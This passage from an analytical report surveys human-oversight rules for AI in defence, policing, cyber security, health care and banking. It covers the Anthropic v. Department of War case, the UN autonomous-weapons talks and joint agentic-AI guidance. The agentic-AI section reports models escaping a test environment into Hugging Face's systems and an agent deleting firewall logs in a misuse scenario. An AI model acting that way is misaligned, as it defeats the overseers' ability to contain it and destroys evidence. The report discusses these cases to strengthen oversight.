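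The strategy gives more weight to speed and less to checking. It lists testing and certification among the possible "blockers" to remove, and directs the department to accept that moving too slowly is riskier than "imperfect alignment", meaning models that don't reliably do what people intend. A Barrier Removal Board, which meets monthly, can waive any requirement that isn't in statute. The memo doesn't mention Directive 3000.09, but the directive isn't a statute, so the board appears able to waive its requirements too.

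Hegseth redefined "responsible AI", a term the department had used since 2020 for its principles on judgment, traceability and the ability to switch a system off. Under his definition, models must be free of ideological "tuning" that makes their answers less truthful, and free of supplier usage policies that could limit lawful military applications. He gave officials 180 days, until 8 July 2026, to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services.

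What that phrase permits depends on what the law forbids. Humanitarian law and the Constitution still apply, but the directive's standard of human judgment is departmental policy, so a use could breach it and still be lawful. A supplier that signs the clause gives up its own limits on use and relies on the department to follow the department's internal limits.

### Anthropic v. Department of War

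Anthropic refused to sign without two exceptions. *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) describes the history, most of which neither side disputes.

US defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's model Claude since 2024. The company's terms for military customers allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In autumn 2025 the defence department asked Anthropic to drop all restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept those two prohibitions. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, then exchanged draft contract language with Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, for three months.

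On 24 February 2026 Hegseth met Amodei, praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but set a deadline of 5 p.m. on 27 February. If Anthropic didn't agree by then, the department would designate it a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that might sabotage national-security systems, or might invoke the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without restrictions. Amodei publicly refused on 26 February.

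At 3:47 p.m. on the 27th, before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Between then and 3 March, the government also designated the company a supply-chain risk and barred defence contractors from doing any business with it, even business unrelated to the military.

Anthropic sued, and on 27 August the court granted it summary judgment on most of its claims, holding that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its speech, punished it without a prior hearing, and violated the statute on supply-chain risks. The government's whole rationale was in a four-page memorandum, which officials wrote after two of the three measures. By the time of the ruling, they had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model and were arguing instead that Anthropic's hostility in the press made it untrustworthy.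 The court thought their conduct contradicted this, because they had kept pursuing a contract with the company. Anthropic lost its separation-of-powers claim and its claims against some agencies that had taken no relevant action or only interim steps.

The court cancelled the unlawful measures and found an injunction appropriate. The ruling doesn't restore Anthropic's contracts, because the department may choose any supplier. It also leaves the "any lawful use" policy in place. While the case was pending, the government was discussing work with Anthropic on a newer model, Mythos.

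None of this settled who should set the limits. The government's case is partly democratic, because voters can remove a president but not the head of a software company. Hegseth told Anthropic that its competitors would never hold "any veto power" over the department. The case is also practical. A commander in the middle of an operation can't ask a supplier whether her drone counts as "lethal autonomous warfare", and if each supplier had its own definitions, the same mission could be permitted with one model and forbidden with another.

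Anthropic accepted that the military, not private companies, makes military decisions. Its argument about weapons was mainly technical. It had trained and tested Claude, and didn't think the model was reliable enough to choose whom to kill. Its argument about surveillance was legal. AI can assemble scattered, lawfully available information about millions of people, and Anthropic thought existing law "was not written to address" this. Anthropic also offered to help the department move to another supplier, so the word "veto" somewhat overstates what it was claiming.

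The technical argument can be answered well in principle, because Directive 3000.09 already requires realistic testing, and military testers may know more than a supplier about battlefield conditions. That answer holds only if realistic testing continues under a strategy that treats it as a possible blocker. The surveillance argument is harder to answer, because the directive does not cover surveillance and "any lawful use" relies on the very laws whose adequacy is in question.

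The company's restrictions were weak oversight, though, because Anthropic couldn't see how the department used Claude or enforce its terms by technical means. It would probably have learned of a breach only from the department or the press.

### The Senate's text for the defence bill

Congress could settle part of the dispute by changing what is lawful. On 10 June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee finished its draft of the defence authorisation bill for fiscal 2027, with a set of rules for autonomous weapons and military AI. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), the text would make "appropriate levels of human judgment" a statutory requirement and add details that the directive leaves open:

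- Human operators must be able to supervise the system, and it must give them adequate monitoring data. Read strictly, this could exclude a drone that loses radio contact when the enemy jams it.
- The system must include a method of intervening or ending its operation.
- It must have fail-safes that let people take manual control.
- It must keep records of the data and logic behind its selection of targets. After a strike on the wrong building, investigators could then check whether the drone misread the building or had the wrong information about it.
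- The department must keep a repository of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. Near misses matter because serious accidents are too rare to show most faults.
- Neither AI nor autonomous systems may take part in any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. The ban doesn't extend to choosing nuclear targets, which a separate bill by Senator Kirsten Gillibrand would cover.

The text would also write the directive's review process into law, so that a future secretary couldn't abolish it alone. The Pentagon's operational test office would have to check that weapons work against adaptive adversaries, although this year's budget request would cut that office's funding by two-thirds. The committee urged the department to "maximize uses" of the technology and didn't intend to slow its adoption.

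According to NOTUS, the bill includes two provisions that go beyond weapons. One would forbid the military to plan attacks with AI without appropriate human judgment, which would extend that standard to the targeting software that the directive's review does not cover. The other would forbid using AI to track constitutionally protected groups or individuals in the United States. This overlaps with Anthropic's second exception, though the Arms Control Association found the committee's protections against domestic surveillance less specific than those in rival Democratic bills. Neither provision defines judgment, so an officer who approves a target after twenty seconds might comply.

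These rules are not yet law. When NOTUS reported on the bill over the summer, the Senate's version still included the human-judgment requirement, the nuclear ban and the incident reporting, but it hadn't reached the floor. On 3 December lawmakers were still weighing additions to the annual defence bill, according to the Washington Sun's *Lawmakers Look for Trump's Approval to Move on Stricter AI Chip Export Controls* (2026), so it was unclear which of the committee's rules would survive.

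### Britain and NATO

Unlike the American directive, British policy rules out some AI-enabled weapons. In 2022 the Ministry of Defence said it opposed those that operate without "meaningful and context-appropriate human involvement". Setting the weapon's limits in advance can count as such involvement, however, so both countries might allow the commander's drone. NATO's 2021 principles for military AI don't require a person to approve each strike either, but they do include explainability and traceability, both of which became contentious requirements at the United Nations.

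### Meaningful human control and the UN talks

Campaigners and many states want a treaty that requires "meaningful human control" over each use of force. The International Committee of the Red Cross, the guardian of humanitarian law, repeated the demand in *Autonomous weapons* (2026), two days into the November 2026 conference. No weapons treaty contains the phrase. It is a proposed legal standard, and its supporters partly disagree about what would satisfy it.

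The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which 128 countries have ratified. From 2024 to 2026 a group of government experts under a Dutch ambassador, Robert in den Bosch, worked through successive drafts. The December 2025 draft, CCW GGE on LAWS's *Rolling Text* (2025), used the compromise phrase "context-appropriate human judgement and control". It combined "judgement", the American term, with "control", the campaigners' term, and "context-appropriate" allowed the amount of both to vary with the situation.

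The compromise did not settle the main question, which is whether a person must always have direct control or oversight while a weapon selects and engages its target, or can exercise control indirectly, for instance beforehand. Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3* records that In den Bosch put this question to delegations. The commander's drone is illegal if control must be direct. If control can come beforehand, the drone is legal as long as she has set its limits carefully, and the treaty would require little that Directive 3000.09 doesn't already require.

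The experts adopted their final report by consensus on 4 September 2026. It contains "a set of elements of an instrument", a draft of what an agreement could include, but does not decide whether the agreement would be binding.

The report characterises a lethal autonomous weapon as one that can identify, select and engage a target, causing loss of life, without intervention by a human operator. In a United Nations transcript of the closing session, In den Bosch explained how this applies to groups of targets. An enemy formation that personnel have picked out is a specific group of targets. If personnel give the weapon a category and the weapon identifies which objects belong to it, the weapon still fits the characterisation. The drone looking for a model of radar would therefore count.

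In *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026), the lawyer Aurel Sari points out that the report's wording is hard to apply to networks. The report describes a weapon and other components "operating together", whereas earlier drafts required functional integration. In a modern network, one sensor may find a target, a separate program may confirm it and any of several launchers may fire, so the parts that make up "the weapon" can change from one attack to the next. A sensor or analysis program might need a legal review as part of a weapon merely because it could feed into one.

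The report requires human judgment and control, but it lost several provisions in the final days. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) blames "certain states, including Russia and the United States" for this. The adopted version drops the references to design and development, to ethical considerations, and to predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability. The last four had been the draft's main demands for transparency and responsible practice. The summary by In den Bosch in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties* suggests that some of this remains, because the measures are still based on a requirement that people can understand a weapon's use and anticipated effects.

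Governments interpret even the surviving words differently. Before the adoption, Turkey stated for the record that "control and human judgment", apparently the final wording, creates no legal standard beyond existing humanitarian law and doesn't require constant direct control. Turkey also opposed using the text as the basis for a binding treaty.

By September, 76 states supported negotiating a binding agreement. Seventy of them were parties to the convention, a majority of its members, but the convention works by consensus. Before the Review Conference, Brazil, Austria and five other countries proposed that it launch negotiations. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reported that the conference opened on 16 November, ran over into Saturday the 21st and agreed only to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028. *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’*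 (Stanciuc, 2026) attributes the failure to start formal negotiations to Russia. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the result a "significant achievement" but admitted that one could see the glass as half empty. The result missed the 2026 deadline that the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, had set.

### A new treaty or existing law

Russia and the United States, among others, argue that existing law is enough. Humanitarian law already forbids a commander to launch a drone she can't direct at military targets, whether a person or a program would make the mistake. Russia told the September preparatory meeting that human control is important for complying with the law, but that states should choose its form. It also argued that autonomous weapons could reduce harm in war. If a drone can tell a radar from a bus better than a frightened gunner can, a rule that keeps the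 gunner in charge may lead to more civilian deaths. A detailed standard for control could also ban defensive weapons that have to react faster than people can.

The Red Cross's own analysis gives this view some support. In an August working paper, the ICRC (2026) welcomed a draft ban on using autonomous weapons whose effects people can't anticipate and limit, and explained that the draft implements the existing ban on indiscriminate attacks. In that respect, a treaty would partly restate existing law.

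Supporters of a treaty answer that the existing duties were written for people who choose their targets. The drone might destroy a weather station whose equipment resembles the radar, even though the commander never saw the station and the programmer never intended to hit it. Criminal liability for attacking civilians generally depends on what someone knew or intended, so both might escape it. In den Bosch described this concern to Reuters, in a report carried by ThePrint, saying that humanitarian law places obligations on states and individuals, not machines, and that some governments see a gap in accountability. A treaty could narrow that gap by regulating the decision to launch. If it required the commander to know how often the drone confuses the two objects and to limit the drone's search accordingly, a court could judge whether she had done so, even though nobody chose the station as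 a target.

Austria argued in September that without common rules, each country will interpret the law for itself. National rules can also be unstable. In the United States, one 2026 memo empowered a board to waive the rules, and another ordered a revision of the main directive.

The case for relying on existing law seems strongest on the outcomes of attacks, because few attacks that a treaty would forbid for harming civilians are clearly legal today. It is weaker on preparation, because humanitarian law requires precautions but doesn't specify how predictable a weapon must be or what its operator must understand about it. The experts cut both subjects from their text. Turkey's statement is also evidence that not everyone agrees on what the law requires.

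A treaty would still be hard to enforce. An inspector who examines a drone may be unable to tell whether a person approves its strikes, because a software update can remove that step overnight. Supporters could negotiate a treaty outside the convention, where no single country could block it, as happened with the 1997 ban on anti-personnel landmines. But Russia and the United States never joined that ban, and a new treaty would not bind them if they refused to join it.

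## Rules for police, border control and cyber security

Armed forces write most of their own rules on AI, but police and border agencies are also subject to general law, including much of the EU's AI Act. Rules for police and border agencies often set out human oversight as a fixed sequence of steps, because an officer already needs grounds to arrest someone. Guidance on cyber security is mostly voluntary, and some in the field argue that attacks now move too fast for defenders to wait for human approval.

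### One face-recognition search in Detroit

Suppose a camera films a man breaking into a Detroit pharmacy. A detective picks the clearest frame, known as the probe image, and requests a search. The software compares the face with a database of photographs and returns a candidate list of the most similar ones. If it always returns the 20 closest faces, it will list 20 people even when the burglar isn't in the database.

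Detroit's rules are unusual because a court can enforce them. In June 2024 the city settled a lawsuit by Robert Williams. Police had arrested him after software wrongly flagged his driver's licence photo as a likely match for a man on a shop's security video (Fortune, 2024).

Once the detective has a candidate list, an examiner compares the faces on it with the probe image. The most detailed advice on this step comes from the Facial Identification Scientific Working Group, a body of forensic practitioners. It recommends comparing features such as the ears, nose and scars one by one instead of judging overall likeness. A blurred frame may show too few of these features for a useful comparison.

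The second check comes from department policy. After Williams's arrest, Detroit's police began to require three independent sign-offs before detectives could use a match in an investigation, according to their statement in Michigan Public's *It didn't make sense at all* (2024). In the same statement, they describe a match as only a tip. But if all three people look at the same blurred frame and the same lookalike, they may all make the same mistake.

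The settlement is strictest about corroborating evidence. According to ACLU's *Civil Rights Advocates Achieve the Nation’s Strongest Police Department Policy*, police may not arrest anyone solely on a face-recognition result, or on a photo line-up that directly follows one. They also can't hold a line-up until they have independent and reliable evidence linking the suspect to the crime. A line-up straight after a search proves little, because the software picked the suspect for his resemblance to the culprit. A witness who saw the culprit is likely to pick the suspect too, even if he is innocent, and the detective would then be counting the same resemblance twice.

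In the pharmacy case, the suspect's fingerprint on the till would justify a line-up. It is less clear whether his living two streets away would, since the listed terms don't say how much evidence is enough. The department must also train officers on the technology's risks, including its higher error rate for people of colour, and audit every case since 2017 in which it used face recognition to obtain an arrest warrant. The court can enforce the agreement for four years.

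### The EU's two-person check

If the pharmacy were in Lyon, the AI Act would cover the search once its high-risk rules take effect. Under Article 14(5), which the compliance firm Blue Note Logic reproduces, nobody may act on a match until at least two people with "the necessary competence, training and authority" have separately verified and confirmed it. A vendor could comply by having the software hide the match from the detective until two examiners had each logged in and confirmed it.

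The article specifies how many people must check but gives little detail on how they should do it. "Separately" ought to rule out a colleague who reads the first examiner's conclusion and countersigns it, though the text doesn't forbid the second examiner to see that conclusion. It also sets no minimum time or standard of similarity. Suppose each examiner wrongly accepts one false match in ten. If their mistakes are unrelated, both will accept only one in a hundred. But a close lookalike tends to fool both, so the combined figure could be nearer one in ten.

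Police, migration, border and asylum authorities don't need the second person where the requirement is deemed disproportionate under EU or national law. Legislators can therefore remove the check for the bodies most likely to run such searches. The exemption grew during the negotiations, as Biometric Update's *New compromise on AI Act redefines biometric recognition conditions* reported at the time.

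A police force that is exempt from the two-person check is still bound by Article 26(10), which covers searches of recorded images. Officers generally need authorisation from a court or a similar authority, within 48 hours at the latest. They don't need it for the initial identification of a potential suspect from objective, verifiable facts directly linked to the offence, and this exception probably covers the pharmacy search. But in every case the article prohibits police from basing a decision with adverse legal effects, such as an arrest, solely on the software's output.

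In Lyon, one examiner's confirmation could be enough if French law allowed it, but the detective would need something more before making an arrest, and the Act doesn't specify what. A witness picking the suspect out of a line-up would arguably meet this requirement, although in Detroit a line-up straight after the search would not count.

### Live face recognition in Britain

Police using live facial recognition first compile a watchlist of people they are looking for, according to *Live facial recognition*, guidance from the College of Policing, the professional body for police in England and Wales. Cameras then film people who walk through a "zone of recognition", and the software detects each face and extracts its features for comparison with the list. The College says forces should put up signs early enough for people to avoid the zone.

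The College of Policing explains that an officer manually reviews each alert from facial recognition software before anyone decides whether to approach the person. An alert alone doesn't justify an arrest. The UK government's *Police use of facial recognition factsheet* says that the officer must first have reasonable grounds for thinking the person is responsible for an offence.

This procedure relies less than Detroit's on comparing images and more on the police stop that follows. The reviewing officer may have only seconds before the person walks away, but the officer who stops him can ask his name and look at his documents. If those checks work, a person who is falsely matched will be questioned but not held overnight.

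Under the data rules, the system immediately and automatically deletes the biometric data of anyone who doesn't match, and the force destroys the watchlist after each operation. This protects passers-by, but it makes it hard for a force to find out later how many wanted people its cameras missed. Thirteen forces had used the technology by November 2025, and all must follow the College's guidance.

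The College of Policing's *Terminology* also defines how forces should measure errors. Its false alert rate is the number of people who wrongly trigger an alert as a share of everyone who passes the camera. If 50,000 people pass and the software produces ten correct alerts and ten false ones, the false alert rate is 0.02%, yet half the alerts that reach the reviewing officer are wrong. The College's treatment of accuracy as the combined result of the technology and the human decision is sounder. To measure accuracy this way, a force has to record its officers' decisions as well as the software's alerts.

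The EU is stricter than Britain about who may authorise live searches. According to the European Commission's *Recital 35*, a court or an independent authority should approve each police use beforehand, except in urgent cases. In Britain, a senior officer of the force authorises it. In both systems, the authorisation covers only whether police may search, so someone still has to judge whether a particular match is correct.

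### The INTERPOL and UNICRI toolkit

Many police forces have no policy like Detroit's to start from. To help them, the international police organisation INTERPOL and UNICRI, the United Nations' crime and justice research institute, published the EU-funded *Artificial Intelligence Toolkit* in June 2023. According to the toolkit, member countries had asked INTERPOL for guidance on developing, buying and using AI.

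An agency using the toolkit mainly writes assessments of itself and its systems. INTERPOL and UNICRI's *Organizational Roadmap* describes the organisational components that responsible use requires, and the agency then fills in a questionnaire on how ready it is. It uses a separate risk questionnaire to identify the weaknesses and threats that a particular system might bring. For example, a force buying face-recognition software could record there that examiners may accept lookalikes, and how it plans to address this. UNICRI also lists a workbook among the practical tools.

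Cansu Canca, whose work underlies much of the toolkit, told Northeastern Global News that its first step is to ask whether the agency needs AI at all, because any new tool adds a risk. Agencies can easily skip this step when a vendor offers them a free trial.

The toolkit is guidance, and UNICRI says national authorities keep "full autonomy" over how they use AI. An agency could complete every questionnaire honestly and still let a detective arrest someone based on a match alone, unless its own rules or national law forbade it.

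### Passenger data at the EU's borders

The two-person check doesn't cover software that uses booking data to flag air passengers as possible criminals. That software falls under the EU's 2016 directive on passenger name records. Airlines send this data to a national passenger information unit, which automatically checks it against police databases and preset criteria.

Suppose the software flags a woman because she paid cash for a one-way ticket on a route that drug smugglers use. Article 6 requires the unit to review her match individually "by non-automated means", to verify whether the police or another authority needs to act. Article 7 forbids that authority to base a decision that significantly affects her solely on the automated processing. The directive specifies who reviews the match and at what stage, but not what the reviewer should look at or for how long.

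The EU's Court of Justice filled part of this gap in June 2022, in a case brought by the Belgian human rights group Ligue des droits humains. It ruled that units must document the review and have objective criteria for it. If the reviewer and the software disagree, the authorities must prefer the reviewer's result.

The court also ruled out self-learning systems that change their own criteria without human intervention, partly because people might not be able to tell why such a system had flagged a passenger. That would make the individual review redundant. Oversight depends on transparency here because a reviewer who knows that a cash payment triggered the flag can look for an innocent explanation. If she doesn't know the reason, she can do little more than confirm that the software flagged the right passenger.

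### AI in water plants and power stations

In December 2025 the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and eight partner agencies issued voluntary guidance, *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*. Operational technology refers to the systems that control physical equipment such as pumps and dams.

The agencies distinguish AI that advises from AI that acts. If a model predicts that a pump at a water plant will fail, engineers can handle the prediction through the plant's usual process for approving changes. If a model adjusts the chlorine dose itself, a fault can escalate before anyone notices. The agencies therefore advise plants to limit how much AI controls equipment without a human in the loop, and to require a person to step in at certain points, such as when the dose crosses a safety threshold. They also say that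 large language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in these settings.

The guidance is unusually specific about evidence. Staff should learn to check the AI's output against other sources, such as vibration sensors, voltage readings or their own senses. An engineer who touches the pump gets information that the model lacked, whereas Detroit's three reviewers get no extra information if they all see the same frame. Logs should include timestamps, inputs and outputs, and identify the AI separately from human users, so investigators can tell whether the model or the night operator changed the dose.

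It is vaguer about how much a person can handle. In a fictional example, a company wants to predict generator failures 30 days ahead, cut downtime by 25% and keep data transfers below 80% of network capacity, but it requires only that false alarms be "rare". The agencies warn elsewhere that false alarms distract operators and can lead to further errors.

### Which actions of an AI agent need approval

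AI agents can plan and carry out a series of actions by themselves. In May 2026, security agencies from Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the UK and the US published joint guidance on these systems, *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (Australian Signals Directorate, 2026). The agencies advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks.

An AI agent can do something dangerous even when its task is harmless. In one of the agencies' scenarios, a malicious employee asks an agent to install a security patch and also "clean up the firewall logs". The agent's permissions allow both, so it installs the patch and destroys records that could have revealed an intrusion.

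The agencies therefore recommend prior human approval for high-impact actions. Their examples of where to put approval checkpoints include:

- resetting a system;
- sending data out of the network;
- deleting critical records.

Requests to delete logs should wait in quarantine until a person reviews them. The system's designers or operators, never the agent, decide which actions need approval. Other agents may approve actions with moderate stakes, but high-stakes actions need a person's approval as well.

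Other tasks can run under supervision. The agencies suggest increasing an agent's autonomy in stages and reducing it after failures. The Digital Transformation Agency's *Agentic AI addendum*, a standard for Australian government agencies, also allows a human to supervise an agent without approving each action, but calls for processes for humans to intervene in irreversible or high-risk actions.

The joint guidance recommends that organisations log prompts, tool calls, the agent's reasoning, its decisions and actions, and any change in its permissions. The agent shouldn't be able to write to these logs. The agencies admit that the logs can be long, repetitive and hard to interpret, so an organisation could follow this advice fully and still struggle to work out what went wrong.

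The guidance is clear about who decides where approval is needed, but each organisation must decide what counts as "high impact" by rating an action's potential impact, likelihood and reversibility. The agencies don't say how long an approver should take or what information they should see. Someone asked to approve the deletion of 4,000 records at the end of a shift, with no explanation, would therefore still formally count as a human in the loop.

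Human approval also works only if the agent can't bypass it. In July the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) described a test in which OpenAI's models broke out of their test environment through a previously unknown software flaw and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI had deliberately left off the safeguards that normally restrict such activity. In response, the directorate repeated its advice on approval points and ways to halt an agent. The May guidance had already recommended regularly testing whether agents can bypass human approval.

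In August, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre issued interim guidance calling for isolated environments and an emergency shutdown (CIR Magazine, *NCSC*). The Centre also told organisations to decide first how much autonomy an agent needs. In October, three US agencies listed ten voluntary practices for incidents in which an AI agent goes rogue (Townsend, 2026, *US Agencies Detail Incident Response Practices for Rogue AI Agents*).

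### Defence at machine speed

Attackers use AI agents too. CISA's *Defending Against Malicious Use of Agentic Offensive Frameworks* (30 November 2026) says the agency has responded to many such incidents at US public bodies and critical infrastructure organisations. The attackers use familiar techniques, but faster and against more targets at once.

Some security executives conclude that defenders can't wait for human approval. *Humans Can’t Keep Up With AI Agents And Shouldn’t Try* (Witts, 2026) quotes Google Cloud's chief operating officer, who called a human in the loop "just too slow" for many defence processes and said a breach can now take as little as thirty seconds. Google sells automated defences, but his point doesn't depend on that. If a breach takes thirty seconds, an analyst who needs five minutes to read an alert will approve the response after the attacker has got in. The Cipher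 Brief's *The Limits of Human Oversight at Machine Speed* says human review may be both a safeguard and a "structural disadvantage".

The usual reply is that only some actions need approval. An article in SecurityWeek recommends automating containment in the first seconds of an attack, then handing over to people when the system's confidence drops or the stakes get too high. *Governing Machine-speed Cyber Defence* (Yazdinejad, Karimipour and Nathwani, 2026) also proposes explicit thresholds for human intervention. Suppose a hospital laptop starts copying patient records to an unknown server. An agent can disconnect it immediately, and an analyst can reconnect it a few minutes later if that was a mistake. Wiping the laptop would destroy data and evidence, so that decision can wait for a person.

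The joint guidance recommends rating an action's impact as well as its reversibility. This makes sense because a reversible action can still cause harm. Staff can reconnect a server that controls the supply of medicines, for example, but patients may miss doses while it is offline.

A series of permissible steps can add up to serious harm, a problem Modern War Institute raises about military systems. An AI agent might suspend forty accounts one at a time and lock out the whole night shift, even though an analyst could restore each account in seconds. Approval rules for individual actions wouldn't catch this, but a cap on suspensions per hour would.

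The institute also argues that when an agent finishes an action before its supervisor can intervene, it has in practice acted without authority. One answer is to give the authority in advance. CISA's November alert advises organisations to name people who can carry out preapproved and tested containment actions during an incident. Organisations can then decide which servers are safe to disconnect before an attack happens. But a person still has to start each action, which may take longer than thirty seconds.

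An organisation could go further and let software trigger the preapproved actions. People would then exercise control mostly through the limits they had set beforehand, as a commander does when launching an autonomous drone. This is easier to justify for disconnecting a laptop than for launching a weapon, because the organisation can rehearse the disconnection on its own network and undo it. It is harder to justify in a water plant, where an abrupt disconnection could be dangerous. CISA and its partners recommend that such plants have failsafes that return control to conventional automation or manual operation.

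## Rules for health care, finance and public benefits

A doctor choosing a long-term treatment, a banker considering a loan or an official recalculating a benefit usually has more time than an analyst facing a thirty-second cyber attack. The rules for health care, finance and public benefits therefore focus more on what that person can learn about the software, and who checks it, than on whether the person can step in fast enough.

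### When a doctor can check the software's reasoning

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has long regulated software that helps diagnose or treat patients as a medical device. In 2016 Congress exempted some software that advises health professionals. The agency explains how it interprets the exemption in non-binding guidance, FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), which it issued on 29 January to replace a version from three weeks earlier. Software must meet four criteria to be exempt:

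- It doesn't analyse medical images, or signals and patterns from tests and sensors. A program may use one blood-glucose result from a laboratory, but not the stream of readings from a continuous monitor.
- It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as symptoms, test results or clinical guidelines.
- It supports a health professional's judgment without replacing or directing it. Software that advises patients remains a device.
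- It enables the professional to "independently review the basis" for its recommendations, so that she doesn't rely primarily on them.

The fourth criterion makes transparency a condition of the exemption. According to *2026 FDA Guidance* (2026), a transcript of the document by the regulatory consultancy Innolitics, the FDA recommends telling doctors what the software is for, which patients it suits and what data it needs. The FDA also recommends giving them a plain-language account of how the developers built and tested the software, including whom they tested it on. For each patient, the software should show the doctor the relevant facts and flag any that are missing or corrupted.

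Two of the FDA's examples show when software that advises doctors can be exempt from regulation as a medical device. One program lists treatments for kidney failure. It can be exempt because it identifies the clinical guidelines it follows, shows how the patient's details match them and indicates any missing data. Another program suggests what to do after a routine mammogram, using the patient's records and the radiologist's findings. Its developers trained it on 100,000 cases from ten clinical sites, and the doctor has enough time and training to assess its advice. But she can't see exactly which information it used, whether the training and test data were independent, or which variables most influenced the recommendation. The FDA therefore treats the second program as a device, regardless of which of the two is more accurate.

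The FDA doesn't exempt software for critical, time-sensitive decisions from regulation as a medical device, because an explanation is of little use to a doctor who has no time to read it. A program that detects sepsis and raises an alarm is a device however well it explains its output. The agency cites automation bias, which it says increases when people must act urgently. The agency includes in this both following bad advice and failing to act because the software gave no prompt.

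The 2022 version of the guidance discussed automation bias under the third criterion, and the FDA has now moved it to the fourth. Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) describes the year's updates as incremental, but one may matter more in practice. If only one option is clinically appropriate, the FDA no longer intends to enforce device rules against software that recommends just that option, provided it meets the other criteria. Developers therefore don't have to add bad alternatives to fill out a list. But a doctor may see a single recommended antibiotic with nothing to compare it to, which arguably makes it easier to accept without thinking.

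Human oversight doesn't take a system out of the EU AI Act's high-risk category, but an American vendor can avoid device regulation partly by showing that a doctor can review the software's advice. The exemption is reasonable if the doctor does some of the checking that the regulator would otherwise do. However, the criterion is only that the software is intended to make this review possible, and a doctor with ten minutes per patient may never open the information needed for it. The FDA says only that developers may "in some cases" need to test whether users can understand that information.

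Developers can also sell software whose reasoning doctors can't follow, but they have to meet the rules for medical devices, which can include getting FDA clearance or approval before sale. Software that reads mammograms, which researchers have tested in large trials, is one example. Evidence that such software performs well can partly make up for the fact that doctors can't follow its reasoning.

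### What the doctor has to check and record

The World Health Organization's 2021 guidance, *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence for Health*, sets out six principles, including that people should remain in control of medical decisions. It also calls for a "human warranty", meaning that patients and clinicians help evaluate a system during its development and after its release. Patients might notice a problem that a doctor would miss, such as a symptom questionnaire that people with poor English misunderstand. The guidance isn't binding, and it leaves governments and hospitals to decide who evaluates the systems.

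Professional bodies instruct individual doctors more directly. In April 2024 the Federation of State Medical Boards, which represents the authorities that license American doctors, advised that a doctor who fails to apply human judgment to an AI's output violates her professional duties. She should be able to give a rationale for following the AI's recommendation, and without one she may fall below the standard of care even if the patient does well. If she departs from the recommendation, she should document why and be prepared to defend the decision if the patient comes to harm.

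The federation's advice is that doctors need a reason whether they follow the software or depart from it, but it specifically tells them to write the reason down when they depart. This creates a useful record of disagreements. It also makes agreeing slightly quicker and safer for the doctor, an odd incentive in advice meant to protect independent judgment. A hospital could remove that incentive by asking for one line of reasoning in both cases.

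### Testing a bank's model

US bank regulators have focused on models rather than on each decision. In 2011, the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency issued SR 11-7, which became the standard guidance on model risk. On 17 April 2026, the two agencies and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced it with the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026).

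Both versions center on "effective challenge", or critical analysis by people who can get a model changed. These people need expertise, enough independence to stay objective, and enough standing in the bank for others to act on their findings. A junior analyst who finds a serious fault but can't delay the launch would lack that standing.

Much of this challenge happens through validation, which normally comes before a model's first use. For software that scores loan applications, validators would first examine its conceptual soundness, which covers its assumptions, the choice of data and the developers' own tests. They would then compare its predictions with what borrowers did, which the regulators call outcomes analysis. Monitoring continues after launch, because a model built when interest rates were low may predict badly when they rise.

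Suppose the model predicts that 4% of approved borrowers in one score band will default within a year, but 7% do. Across 10,000 loans, that is 700 defaults instead of 400, which validators would almost certainly notice. An employee who approved 30 of those loans would expect about one default and see about two, and could reasonably attribute the difference to chance.

The 2026 guidance is looser than its predecessor, SR 11-7, in several respects. SR 11-7 said validators generally shouldn't be the model's developers or users, or have a stake in its approval. The new guidance still calls for independence in effective challenge, but says the quality of validation depends on the rigour of the review "rather than on organizational structure". It also lets a bank with an urgent business need use a model before validation is complete, with limits or closer monitoring in the meantime.

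A less conspicuous change is that the new section on monitoring doesn't mention overrides, which SR 11-7 told banks to track and analyse. If staff overrode a model often, or if their overrides consistently improved its results, the model probably needed revision. The omission is a loss because the older advice gave validators, who see totals, a way to learn from employees who see individual files. If ten employees each corrected the same mistake, their overrides could have alerted the bank to a general fault.

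The regulators also say that a bank won't face supervisory criticism merely for failing to follow the guidance, but they can still act if poor management of model risk leads to a violation of law or an unsafe or unsound practice. They expect the guidance to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It covers conventional machine learning but excludes generative and agentic AI as too new and fast-changing, so a bank has to devise its own controls for an AI agent that handles loan applications. According to KPMG's *Model Risk Management Revised Interagency Guidance* (2026), the agencies plan to request information on generative and agentic AI.

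These rules exist mainly to keep banks financially sound. The new guidance defines model risk as the potential for "adverse financial consequences", and its description of validation doesn't mention discrimination against borrowers. A model that wrongly refuses many creditworthy people in one neighbourhood might cost the bank very little. Outcomes analysis could also miss the problem, because it covers only the applicants who got loans. Fair-lending law covers discrimination separately, but Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026) reports that the regulators have also withdrawn their 1997 guidance on examining credit-scoring models.

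### Reasons for refusing credit

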